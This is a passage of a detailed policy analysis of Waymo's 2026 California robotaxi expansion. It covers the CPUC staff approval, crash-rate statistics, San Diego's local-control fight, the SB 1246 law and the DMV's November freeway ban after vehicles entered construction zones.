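The timing was awkward for the CPUC's review because Waymo had sent its answers about major disruptions on May 15, three days before the seven cars entered the Bay Area work zones. In a statement that Quartz (2026) published, Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and "proactively notified state and federal regulators". But in California the DMV handles questions about driving, including whether the cars could recognize a closed lane.

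These incidents would not have changed Waymo's headline figures. The filing lists no collisions, and the comparison excludes freeways in any case. When Waymo added data for April through June 2026, the months of the flooded-road and work-zone incidents, the reduction in injury crashes was still 82%, and the reduction in serious crashes had risen slightly, to 95%. The figures also exclude delays to other people. A Waymo stopped in a lane is counted if someone crashes into it, but not if it holds up a fire engine, so cars stopped during the December blackout could block streets all evening without affecting the injury rate.

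### Why 536 crashes is not a crash rate

California's crash dashboard listed 572 crashes involving driverless cars in 2026 up to November 19, and 536 of them (94%) involved Waymo. Critics can misjudge Waymo's safety if they look only at these totals, because the totals don't account for how much of the driving Waymo did.

The 536 crashes are consistent with Waymo having either a lower or a higher crash rate than the other companies combined, depending on its share of the driverless miles in the state. If Waymo drove 98% of those miles, its rate would be about a third of theirs. If it drove 90%, its rate would be about 70% higher. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that incident reports are useful for spotting safety problems, but that comparing safety also requires a measure of how much driving took place. The roads and conditions also have to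 be similar.

Crash totals also rise as a company grows. Waymo drove about 51 million driverless miles from April through June 2026, slightly more than in the entire period IIHS studied. A fleet can become safer per mile and still have more crashes every month. The total also matters to people living on its routes, because it is the number of crashes they have to deal with.

Many of the crashes are very minor. California has long required companies to report property damage of any amount, while human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than $1,000 in damage. Among the Waymo collisions in federal data for which the company estimated the change in speed, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. IIHS judged that 78% of the Level 4 crashes it examined were too small for a reasonable person to report to the police.

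The dashboard is still useful for finding individual crashes and noticing sudden changes. To compare companies, the public would also need their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but IIHS found that Waymo's competitors do not, so the public can check only Waymo's crash rate.

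## The decision of 14 August 2026

Joshua Huneycutt, who manages the CPUC's Transportation Licensing and Analysis Branch, signed the letter that let Waymo start charging in its new territory. Most of the ten-page letter recounts the history of the permits and the comments from supporters and objectors, and about two pages explain the reasoning. Huneycutt also signed the San José approval in 2025, and the interim director of the division above his branch signed the one for Los Angeles in 2024. The five commissioners, whom the governor appoints, took no part.

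Staff approved Waymo's updated Passenger Safety Plan, including its May supplement. The approval authorized paid driverless rides throughout the area the DMV had opened in November 2025, and paid rides in the Ojai van. Staff granted the expansion "as requested", with no cap on the number of cars, no schedule for phasing them in and no new reporting duties.

### What counts as a protest

Staff had to deal with the two San Diego protests before approving anything. Rule 7.4.2 of the CPUC's *General Order 96-B* allows six grounds for a protest. The right-hand column gives made-up examples of what might have qualified in Waymo's case.

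| Ground in Rule 7.4.2 | A protest that might have qualified |
|---|---|
| The company did not properly serve or announce the letter | Waymo left people on the required mailing lists out |
| The request would break a law or CPUC order, or no law or order authorizes it | Waymo asked to charge for rides on roads the DMV had not approved |
| The analysis, calculations or data contain material errors or omissions | The plan skipped one of the eight required subjects |
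| The same request is pending in a formal CPUC proceeding | Waymo had already filed a full application for the same territory |
| The request needs a formal hearing or does not suit an advice letter | Witnesses disputed whether Waymo really had the support staff it described |
| The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory | Waymo planned worse rider support in San Diego than elsewhere |

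As San Francisco found in 2023, the rule also bars protests that would reopen an earlier CPUC order or that rest on policy objections.

The CPUC wrote these rules for utilities, so its examples are about prices. If the commission has set a price band, a customer can protest that a company's price falls outside the band, but not that a price within it is unfair. For robotaxis, the Deployment Decision sets the limits. An objector can argue that Waymo's plan fails to cover one of the eight required subjects, but not that the CPUC should have chosen different subjects.

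### Where staff sent San Diego's arguments

San Diego MTS had argued that stalled cars could block its trolleys and buses, that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade, and that local governments should have a say. Its taxi committee had made the last two arguments at more length. Staff rejected these arguments together as an attempt to relitigate the Deployment Decision, and said where each kind of issue should be raised.

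Staff assigned the question of whether the cars can operate safely on public roads to the DMV. That question covers most of MTS's points about trolley tracks, although staff did not discuss tracks specifically. The DMV had approved the San Diego map on November 21, 2025, 29 days before the San Francisco blackout that MTS cited, so it could not have considered the blackout. The DMV can restrict a permit it has already granted, but MTS no longer had a DMV application to oppose.

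Staff referred the issue of taxi competition to the CPUC's open rulemaking on autonomous vehicles, R.25-08-013, because any rule on the subject would affect every robotaxi company. They also referred the issue of local control to that rulemaking.

The charge of relitigating fits local control well, since the CPUC had considered and refused a city veto in 2020. It fits taxi jobs less clearly. Staff cited no passage of the Deployment Decision about them, and relied on a footnote saying that the commission had dismissed similar arguments in its 2023 rulings on Waymo and Cruise. The charge fits the blackout worst, because the commissioners wrote the rules before hundreds of robotaxis stopped across a city. Even so, new evidence does not make a protest valid unless it bears on one of the six grounds, and MTS had not connected the blackout to a defect in Waymo's plan.

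San Diego councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera had predicted this sort of treatment in January. Elo-Rivera told the Times of San Diego (2026) that companies like Waymo go through only "a 20-day desk review" while taxi drivers and small businesses "jump through endless hoops". The number is wrong, because 20 days is how long the public has to object, and staff took 198 days to decide. But "desk review" is a fair description, because staff worked from documents, held no hearing and took no testimony.

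### Complete, but safe enough?

Staff found that Waymo had complied with the Deployment Decision and that its plan was "complete relative to the requirements". They did not assess whether the service was safe enough for San Diego or Sacramento.

The finding was also narrower than those for the two earlier expansions. In the CPUC's 2024 and 2025 letters, staff called the plan complete and "reasonable for its planned service", and praised Waymo's "attention to continuous evaluation and improvement". Neither phrase appears in the 2026 letter, and staff did not explain why. This may just be a difference in drafting, and the legal effect is the same because staff still found that Waymo had complied. But this was by far the largest of the three expansions, so a finding that the plan was reasonable would have meant more here than it did for San José.

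The best argument for so narrow a review is that staff conducted it, rather than the commissioners. Under General Order 96-B, staff may decide an advice letter only when the task is "ministerial", meaning that a technically qualified person could determine objectively whether the commission has already authorized the request. If Huneycutt had weighed the risk to San Diego's trolleys and decided that 200 cars were acceptable but 500 were not, a branch manager would have been making transport policy for a region of more than three million people without instructions from the commissioners. The same freedom would let a more lenient manager waive things that cities care about.

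Consistency also matters because the Deployment Decision applies statewide, as the CPUC reminded Los Angeles in 2024. If each of the 18 counties could reopen the safety question, Waymo might have to win the same argument 18 times, and a smaller competitor might not be able to afford that.

One objection to using an advice letter comes from the CPUC's rulebook, which describes the process as a quick review for requests expected "neither to be controversial nor to raise important policy questions". Los Angeles quoted this passage in its rehearing request and argued that robotaxis are controversial and do raise important policy questions. The commissioners answered that the rulebook also allows an advice letter wherever a CPUC order calls for one, and that the Deployment Decision does. This settles the legal point, but it also lets the commission use a process meant for uncontroversial requests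 on a controversial subject by issuing an order that calls for it.

The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance argued in 2024 that deciding whether a safety plan adequately protects people takes judgment, so the task cannot be ministerial. The CPUC's draft resolution that year replied that the alliance was asking about emergency crews, whom the plan does not have to cover. That reply does not address the subjects the plan must cover. A company must describe how it will "minimize" risks to passengers and give them a "timely" answer. Anyone can check objectively that a plan contains a section on answering calls, but it takes judgment to decide whether 60 seconds is timely when a car has stopped on a trolley track. Staff can avoid that judgment only by treating the rule as requiring no more than a description.

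Staff's questions in May about major disruptions and children riding alone suggest an interest in whether Waymo's measures work, which is hard to reconcile with a test of completeness. Under the rulebook, staff had to reject the letter if "material factual issues" remained after Waymo answered. Nobody outside Waymo and the CPUC knew how many children were riding alone, but that number is not material if the test is completeness.

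Under the rules at the time, staff were right to dismiss both protests. The stronger criticism is that they decided the request themselves instead of sending it to the commissioners. The rulebook requires a commissioners' vote when a request needs more than ministerial action, and in 2023 the commissioners voted on Cruise's large expansion. A vote on Waymo's would have required a published draft and a round of public comment. The commissioners would probably have reached the same result, since they had backed staff's approach in 2024, but they would have heard MTS's argument about the tracks and had the power to change the policy in response.

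### Eighteen counties and no launch date

In the letter, staff approved service in "additional portions of Northern and Southern California" without listing any counties. The DMV's map shows the exact boundary. The list of 18 counties comes from news coverage, including Engadget and KTVU's *Waymo receives approval to expand services across the Bay Area, California*.

| | Counties where Waymo could already charge in at least some places | Counties added |
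|---|---|---|
| North | San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara | Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, Napa, Sacramento, Santa Cruz, Solano, Sonoma, Yolo |
| South | Los Angeles | Orange, Riverside, San Bernardino, San Diego, Ventura |

The split follows the territory in the CPUC's earlier approvals and results in a count of 14 new counties. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* lists 12, possibly because of a mix-up with the 12 counties in the north. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, Waymo could more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco.

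Under the letter, Waymo "may begin" paid service, but it does not have to serve any county, start by any date or cover the whole of any city it enters. It could run a busy service in San Diego and have no cars in Napa for years. Neither Napa residents nor a blind person in Antioch hoping for a ride would have grounds to complain to the CPUC about the lack of service.

Several news accounts were unclear about what the decision changed. The headline of CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) suggested that service was opening, but the summary beneath it placed the new service "in the future". KTVU told residents "across the state" to expect driverless cars in their cities, but 40 of California's 58 counties were outside the territory and many cities inside it had no start date. Since November, the DMV had allowed Waymo's cars to drive in the new communities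 without anyone at the wheel. The August decision let Waymo charge for rides there, but KTVU reported that Waymo could now begin deploying driverless cars.

Steven Greenhut, a columnist at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar mistake about Sacramento. He had watched Waymos test there for months with a human driver "by requirement" and expected that they would now appear "in driverless mode". The state had lifted that requirement nine months earlier. In August, Waymo still had people in the driver's seats because it had not finished testing in Sacramento, and the CPUC's letter did nothing to speed that up. The DMV, not the CPUC, had set the terms on speeds, roads and weather that Greenhut said gave Waymo "great latitude".

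Other outlets were more careful. Electrek wrote that "approval isn't deployment" and that depots, chargers, maps, remote support and vehicles had to come first. *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) also warned that rides would not immediately become available throughout the counties.

### Why did it take 198 days?

Electrek called the process "nearly seven months of regulatory grinding", while Greenhut thought the commission had acted "fairly rapidly by state bureaucratic standards". The fairest comparison is with how long Waymo's earlier letters took.

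| Advice letter | Main territory | Filed | Approved | Days from filing | Days from DMV approval | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco | Dec. 12, 2022 | Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 | 274 | Commissioners |
| 2 | Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | Jan. 19, 2024 | Mar. 1, 2024 | 42 | 50 | Staff |
| 3 | San José and nearby | Mar. 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 | 63 | Staff |
| 4 | Sacramento, San Diego, wider Bay Area and Los Angeles | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 | 266 | Staff |

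This decision took roughly four times as long as the other two staff decisions. Waymo waited 266 days after the DMV's approval, almost as long as it had for its first permit, which needed a draft resolution, two rounds of comments and a vote. Waymo caused 68 of the 266 days itself by filing late.

Staff decided fastest in 2024, when they had five protests to answer, and took 12 days longer in 2025, when they had none, so protests don't explain the differences in timing. The size of the territory, the new vehicle and the questions about the blackout and children are plausible reasons for the delay in 2026, but staff did not say how much each contributed.

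The length of the extension is also odd under the CPUC's rules. Staff need the company's written agreement to go past the first 150 days, which ended on June 27. The further 180 days apply when the commissioners are already considering a resolution. So Waymo probably agreed to the extension to September 25. Without that agreement, staff would have had to decide by June 27 or send the case to the commissioners. A company confident that staff would approve its request had good reason to prefer waiting a few more weeks.

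### Reactions

Waymo announced the decision on X that Friday afternoon, before it appeared on the CPUC's website, so Engadget inferred from the announcement that the suspension was over and asked the agency to confirm. Waymo promised to keep "local officials and residents informed every step of the way", a commitment that gives cities no part in the decision.

Waymo's spokesperson, Sandy Karp, told the Los Angeles Times that the company would expand gradually. Its immediate priorities were to launch in San Diego later in the summer and to keep validating the technology in Sacramento, so Sacramento was still at the testing stage. Karp did not give a date for any of the other new counties.

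Waymo had commercial reasons to move quickly. According to Curry, it reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, and Electrek reported a target of one million by the end of the year. It also had almost 1,000 new Ojai vans sitting in Arizona. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, had worried that competition from Tesla would push Waymo to expand too fast, but Waymo's press statement about a gradual rollout reassured him. The statement is weak grounds for reassurance, because nothing in the permit itself would slow Waymo down.

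Greenhut saw "no downside" to the expansion and cited the lower crash and insurance claim rates that IIHS and Swiss Re had found. Those rates are good reasons to expect fewer injuries. But Greenhut also suggested that the critics' biggest complaint might be the death of a cat in San Francisco, and treated the blocked streets during the blackout as an early problem that Waymo had since dealt with. MTS had complained to the CPUC about those blocked streets, and Waymo's fixes had not yet been tested in another blackout on that scale.

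The approval went against the Teamsters, who had asked for a suspension in February. Peter Finn, their California co-chair, told the Los Angeles Times at the time that the CPUC and the DMV "should have to do more to get a handle on this".

### Ten days to appeal

MTS and its taxi committee had until August 24 to ask the commissioners to review the decision. It is unclear whether either did. They would have had to show that the staff's decision was unlawful or erroneous, and arguing that robotaxis were bad for San Diego would not have been enough. The Teamsters had not filed a protest, so they could have requested a review only in "exceptional circumstances".

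A request for review would still have forced the public vote that the Tier 2 process had avoided, because staff would have had to draft a resolution and put it on the commissioners' agenda. It would not have stopped Waymo from operating, because the CPUC leaves an approval in effect during a review. The review in 2024 took 101 days.

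## San Diego, Sacramento and the dispute over local control, August to November 2026

Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego on September 1, 2026, 18 days after CPUC staff allowed it to charge them. San Diego's politicians then took their objections to the state legislature, because the CPUC had already rejected them. In Sacramento, the other large city in the permit, Waymo does not appear to have opened to the public by early December.

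### San Diego opens in stages

Waymo did not need the August permission to take the drivers out of its cars. On July 8, after months of testing with an employee in the driver's seat, it announced that it would start driverless operation within weeks, according to KPBS's *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego* (2026). Only Waymo employees could ride at first.

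Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, put the San Diego service area at about 40 square miles in August, roughly an eighth of the city's land, with a couple dozen Ojai vans. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) listed Pacific Beach, Normal Heights, La Playa and Southcrest among the neighborhoods served. KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026) reported the first public rides on September 1. From October 14, anyone could download the app and order a car.

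Waymo did not give a separate ridership figure for San Diego. Its October announcement, *From the road* (2026), counted "hundreds of thousands of riders" in San Diego and two cities outside California combined. San Diego's share was probably small. In the spring, Waymo gave about 500,000 rides a week with roughly 3,000 cars, or about 170 rides per car. At that rate, two dozen vans would give about 4,000 rides a week, or about 25,000 in the six weeks before the announcement. The true number could be higher if Waymo added vans in September.

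Some residents noticed the cars mainly at charging stations. The Los Angeles Times' *‘They come in droves’* (2026) quotes José Manjarrés, who drives an electric Ford and said he had waited an hour to charge behind Waymos and found three of them at a station with four spots. Another driver said he sometimes waited more than half an hour. Private companies own the stations, and one of them, EVgo, said its San Diego sites are open to all drivers, including robotaxis. Waymo said it tries to keep its cars from bunching up and builds its own chargers as its service in a city matures. If the fleet still had only a couple dozen vans, the lines were mostly due to a shortage of fast chargers in those neighborhoods.

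### Sacramento waits

Sacramento's leaders were friendlier. When Waymo announced its plans there in February, Mayor Kevin McCarty welcomed them, and Councilmember Phil Pluckebaum described the cars as "yet another strategy" for getting people around safely, according to CBS News' *Waymo officially announces expansion into Sacramento*. Waymo staff drove the first cars manually so that the system could learn the streets. Junshan Zhang, an engineering professor at UC Davis, thought Sacramento was a good place to test because it has dense downtown streets, wide suburbs and semi-rural roads at its edge.

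Waymo linked its arrival in Sacramento to Vision Zero, the city's goal of ending traffic deaths and serious injuries by 2027. More than 300 people had died in traffic there since the council adopted the goal in 2017, according to World Journal's *全美第7城 Waymo自駕計程車將進駐沙加緬度*, a Chinese-language report based on the Sacramento Bee's coverage.

Robotaxis could not soon reduce that number by much. It works out to about 35 deaths a year, so if robotaxis did 1% of the city's driving and had 90% fewer fatal crashes than the drivers they replaced, they would prevent about one death every three years. The 90% is a guess, since Waymo has not driven enough miles to measure its effect on deaths. The council had also approved $4.6 million for quick intersection improvements, which would affect every driver.

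In late July, CBS News' *Sacramento Waymo rollout expected next month as city prepares for driverless vehicles* gave August as the expected launch date. The fire department was worried about the cars after months of reports that robotaxis in other cities were getting in the way of emergency crews. The August date proved optimistic, as Waymo was still testing in Sacramento in the middle of the month.

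Waymo had already been offering driverless rides in the other two regions, in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. It is unclear how much of the new territory around those cities, such as Oakland, Long Beach or Anaheim, Waymo had opened by December.

### What San Diego's council adopted

On September 14, the San Diego City Council passed a resolution on Waymo, unanimously according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Newsweek reported that month that the city "cracks down" on Waymo, but the resolution only stated the council's position. A local law would have required an ordinance. Waymo's service did not change, and the company opened it to everyone a month after the vote.

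The table combines KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) with the sponsors' description from earlier that day, reported in KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

| Whom the council addressed | What it wanted | Who could make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and governor | "Restore local control" over robotaxi service | The state, by passing a law |
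| Robotaxi companies | Stay out of bike lanes and pedestrian paths, obey noise laws, drive less without passengers, use loading zones only for active loading, protect residents' privacy | Police and courts where a law already applies; otherwise only the companies |
| Robotaxi companies | Keep charging hubs and depots away from homes, schools and hospitals | The city, to the extent that its zoning rules allow |
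| San Diego County Regional Airport Authority | Ban robotaxis from the airport | The authority, through its permits |
| Congress | Pass H.R. 10033, which would set federal requirements for coordinating with emergency crews | Congress |

"Restore" is an odd word here. California cities have long regulated taxis, but they never had the power to license robotaxis.

Marni von Wilpert, who sponsored the resolution with Sean Elo-Rivera, complained that local officials had no chance to design policies for Waymo or decide whether it should come. Von Wilpert's main concern was emergency crews. On July 8, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had written to driverless car companies, telling them to fix a pattern of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

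Adam Lane, Waymo's state and local policy manager, called the resolution premature. He told the council that Waymo had spent three months testing at the airport with its leadership and had trained nearly 300 San Diego first responders. Training helps crews move a stopped car but does not prevent the car from blocking them.

The airport request was the most likely to produce a restriction, because the airport authority is independent of the city and issues permits for ground transportation, and von Wilpert sits on its board. A ban would take a choice away from travelers, and in Mass Transit's *Should the San Diego airport ban robotaxis?*, six local economists opposed it. One of them, James Hamilton of UC San Diego, suggested giving robotaxis their own pickup stations and charging them a higher fee than taxis. That seems a better response to crowded curbs than a ban, though it would do less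 for drivers who depend on airport trips.

Drivers had supported the resolution for that reason. Luis Arias, president of San Diego Drivers United, said that technological progress should not come at workers' expense. In July, the president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego had called the competition unfair because a machine does not get tired. This is also one reason Waymo's cars may be safer.

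### A car on the trolley tracks

On Monday, November 16, a Waymo stopped on the tracks at a San Diego trolley station, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026). The most detailed account is secondhand. It comes from Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian article that relied on the local station CBS 8.

By that account, the car was on the crossing at the Little Italy station when the gates came down around it. A station security guard said two passengers saw the gates falling and got out. The empty car then reversed through a lowered gate, breaking the gate and its own rear window. Nobody was hurt. A Waymo employee came and drove the car away after police examined the scene.

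San Diego MTS began investigating why the car had stopped there. Its spokesperson, Mark Olson, said the agency was in contact with Waymo and the CPUC and would report the incident to the DMV. Waymo would not answer questions about it, saying only that it continued to operate safely on city streets and was providing more than half a million rides a week.

In its protest nine months earlier, MTS had warned the CPUC that stalled Waymos could block trolley tracks, and its main concern was delays to its trolleys. The car in Little Italy was on the tracks but could still move, and its passengers were the people most at risk.

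Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan includes measures to keep cars from stopping on tracks, but they did not work at Little Italy, for reasons Waymo has not given. The plan did not cover how Waymo would get riders off a crossing. The two riders left the car, and it is unclear whether a Waymo agent spoke to them first.

Reversing through the gate may have been the right choice once the car was trapped. Safety campaigns tell human drivers to do the same, because the gate arms are made to break. The mistake was stopping there, which human drivers also do. One case in 11 weeks of public service isn't enough to show whether Waymo's cars do it more or less often than people.

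Two days later, the MTS taxi committee took up local control again. Transportation officials argued that the trolley incident and the DMV's week-old freeway ban showed the need for more local say over how robotaxis operate. They were talking with two San Diego members of the State Assembly, LaShae Sharp-Collins and Chris Ward. Their goal had changed little since January, when KPBS reported that the full MTS board had urged the state to let cities decide whether to allow driverless vehicles.

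### What can a California city regulate?

Murga explained that a California city cannot approve or deny a robotaxi service, or tailor it to local conditions. San Diego therefore cannot cap the number of Waymos or set their hours. The Vehicle Code also bars cities from making their own traffic rules on subjects it covers, unless it expressly allows them to.

This leaves cities with enforcement and a few indirect powers. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes two kinds of enforcement in existing law:

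- Police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a manufacturer whose car breaks the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. A 2024 law, AB 1777, created the notice.
- A city attorney can go to court over any violation of law connected with a paid trip by a charter-party carrier, the legal category that includes Waymo. An empty car on its way to a charger might fall outside this.

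Cities can also enforce parking rules and use zoning to decide where depots may go. State rules let emergency officials tell robotaxis to stay out of an area temporarily.

None of these powers gives a city the information it needs to plan. In March, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board had asked for annual reports to the council on disability complaints about Waymo, and for regular audits of its service. The council could ask Waymo for both but not require them.

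Hatlestad (2026), a volunteer with a San Diego climate group, complained in the opinion article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo redacts much of what it reports to the CPUC, including where trips start and end and how long its cars stay stopped. Hatlestad wanted the state to publish the data on stops and locations and to charge a fee for empty miles. By Hatlestad's figures, Waymo drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. Taxis and Uber drivers also travel empty between fares, so the case for the fee depends on how much more empty driving robotaxis do.

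### Two bills from Senator Cortese

State Senator Dave Cortese has tried twice to strengthen the cities' position. His 2024 bill, SB 915, would have required a robotaxi company to get local authorization before carrying passengers in a city. The Oakland City Council and the supervisors of Los Angeles and San Mateo counties backed it, according to Teamsters Joint Council 7's *Teamsters Commend Oakland City Council for Passing Resolution* (2024). The bill died in the Assembly Transportation Committee.

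Support for local control continued after the bill failed. In September 2025, Rubio-Cornejo (2025), the head of Los Angeles's transportation department, recommended in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* that the city back state legislation for it. Neither Oakland nor Los Angeles protested Waymo's application four months later. After the rulings of 2023 and 2024, a city had more to gain from a new law than from another protest at the CPUC.

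Cortese's 2026 bill, SB 1246, was more modest and it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 16 days after San Diego's resolution. It does not let a city refuse a robotaxi service. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarizes what companies will have to do:

- send a "local incident technician" immediately after a crash, or when emergency officials ask for help;
- tell affected local governments where their cars are, and in what condition, if a failure across the fleet could create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response;
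- keep remote drivers in the United States, with licenses valid in California;
- give the DMV quarterly data on response times and obstructions, from which it must publish summary statistics.

City attorneys and county counsels will be able to sue over certain violations, and their city or county will keep any civil penalties. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of the League of California Cities that companies had no duty to send anyone when a car caused an obstruction, which could leave local crews to deal with it.

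The law has two large weaknesses from San Diego's point of view. Its requirements do not take effect until July 1, 2028, nearly two years after Waymo began carrying the public there. The penalty for blocking emergency crews applies only after 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Waymo's retrievals in San Francisco took 10 minutes on average in 2023, so most of the stops that worried the city's fire chief would have been too short to be penalized. A city could perhaps sue sooner if a company failed to send a technician.

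The penalties are also small for a company of Waymo's size, at most $5,000 or $10,000 per violation in the June version of the bill. The published response times may be more useful to cities, since San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego have all had to argue about stalled cars without good data.

Companies did not actively support SB 1246, but Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) noted that amendments seemed to have addressed some of their concerns. An earlier version would have required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes, regardless of distance or traffic, and companies to have at least one remote worker for every three cars. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized both requirements as rigid. The final law leaves the DMV to set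 reasonable response times.

By early December, Sharp-Collins and Ward still had no new bill on local control to support. The legislature had finished its session at the end of August, and the next one was due to open on December 7.

### Local authority or one set of rules

Local officials know their streets, and they know months ahead where crowds will gather for events such as holiday fireworks. Their crews also have to deal with any robotaxi that gets stuck. During San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, several robotaxis stalled in travel lanes among a crowd of more than 100,000, and some ran out of power. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

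Another argument for local control is democratic accountability, which the City of San Diego's *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026) made central to the case. San Diegans can vote out a councilmember who handles robotaxis badly, but they can't vote out CPUC commissioners.

One argument against a patchwork of local rules is that trips cross city lines. A ride from San Diego to Chula Vista normally passes through National City. Under a law like SB 915, any of the three cities could keep the service out, and a blind rider in Chula Vista might lose it because of a decision by a city where they cannot vote. Companies would also have to track and follow different rules in each city. In July, Waymo argued in Sacramento for a consistent framework.

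On October 1, the Minneapolis council voted 7 to 6 for the kind of rule the companies fear, one requiring a licensed human monitor in every robotaxi with immediate access to the steering and brakes. Paying someone to sit in every car removes most of the reason to run a driverless service. Waymo called the rule a "de-facto ban" and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. Councilmember Robin Wonsley, who voted for the rule, said it was intended partly to protect workers.

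Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reported that Denver cannot require permits or data from Waymo, which opened there in September, because Colorado law bars cities from regulating any part of driverless operation. One Waymo drove into a farmers market after treating a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, and Waymo then adjusted the timing of its closures. So a company may well cooperate with a city that has no power over it, but the city has to rely on the company's goodwill.

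The patchwork argument is strong against a local veto or local rules on how companies build and staff their cars, but much weaker against rules about particular places. Waymo already sets such limits for itself, and an order to stay off the Little Italy crossing at rush hour would add one more. The state could avoid most of the confusion by deciding which kinds of local limits are allowed and having cities publish them in a standard format.

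San Diego's politicians made this compromise harder by combining concerns about safety with concerns about jobs. Local control over crossings, loading zones and event traffic would do almost nothing for taxi drivers. To protect their jobs, a city would have to limit the number of robotaxis or ban them, and companies have good reason to resist giving cities that power.

After the July fireworks, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had supported the technology, made the narrower request that the state require companies to share live data with cities, adapt their service during emergencies and show through testing that their cars can handle large events. This would give cities much of the practical protection they want under a single set of rules, but they would still depend on the state to enforce them.

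Congress could also settle the question for both California and San Diego. Senator Cortese's office reported warnings at a hearing that federal proposals such as the SELF DRIVE Act could take away states' authority to regulate autonomous vehicles, which would leave California unable to pass that authority on to San Diego.

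## The freeway ban and the new statewide rules, November to December 2026

On November 11, 2026, 89 days after CPUC staff let Waymo charge for rides in 18 counties, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo could still sell rides throughout the territory, but only on routes that avoid freeways. The DMV acted after several Waymo cars drove into a freeway work zone, as others had in May. It apparently used powers it had gained only in April. Three weeks later, the CPUC's commissioners voted on new robotaxi rules, which deal mostly with other subjects.

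### Burlingame and Interstate 280

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, a few miles south of San Francisco International Airport. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It is unclear how far the cars went into the closure, whether they carried riders or why the software let them in.

The DMV's statement, as given in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, describes a single incident involving three cars, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the three cars entered on separate occasions. The DMV's version is probably right, and a single incident would resemble the cluster of seven cars on May 18.

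On November 6, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop the traffic behind them to keep the road ahead clear. A widely circulated video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

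The two mistakes need different fixes. At Burlingame, the cars had to recognize that part of the road was closed. On Interstate 280, the lanes were open and passing a slow vehicle is usually fine, but the cars had to recognize that these vehicles were slow on purpose and that everyone else had to stay behind them. Software that detects cones very well could still miss this.

### What the DMV ordered

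The DMV decided that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV told the press about the ban on November 17, six days after it took effect.

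MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the DMV applied the restriction to two of Waymo's permits, for deployment and for driverless testing. The ban therefore covers both free and paid rides, and presumably empty cars on their way to a charger. It applies in Los Angeles as well as the Bay Area, where both incidents happened. The DMV did not list its third permit, for testing with a safety driver, so Waymo appears free to keep testing on California freeways with a person at the wheel.

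The ban has no end date. To get it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they are designed to drive in. The DMV will then review the fixes and decide. The finding behind the ban mentions only construction zones, but Waymo must show more than that to get it lifted, so better cone detection alone probably won't be enough.

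The DMV did not announce a pass mark, such as a number of work zones Waymo's cars must handle without error. A fixed number would make the decision easier for outsiders to check, but it would be hard to choose because work zones vary so much and a company could train its software on the kinds in the test.

The best argument against the ban is that nobody has shown Waymo's cars to be worse than human drivers in freeway work zones. People also drive into closed lanes, and sometimes kill workers. The known Waymo cases in 2026 are the 13 in its June recall and the 3 at Burlingame, and none caused a reported injury. Nobody can calculate the cars' error rate, or compare it with that of human drivers, without knowing how many work zones the cars drove through correctly.

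But the DMV had good reason not to wait for that comparison. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, changed its software and told regulators about the fix, but its cars then made a similar mistake. Construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Waymo's published crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they aren't evidence against the ban.

### Waymo pauses everywhere and recalls its cars again

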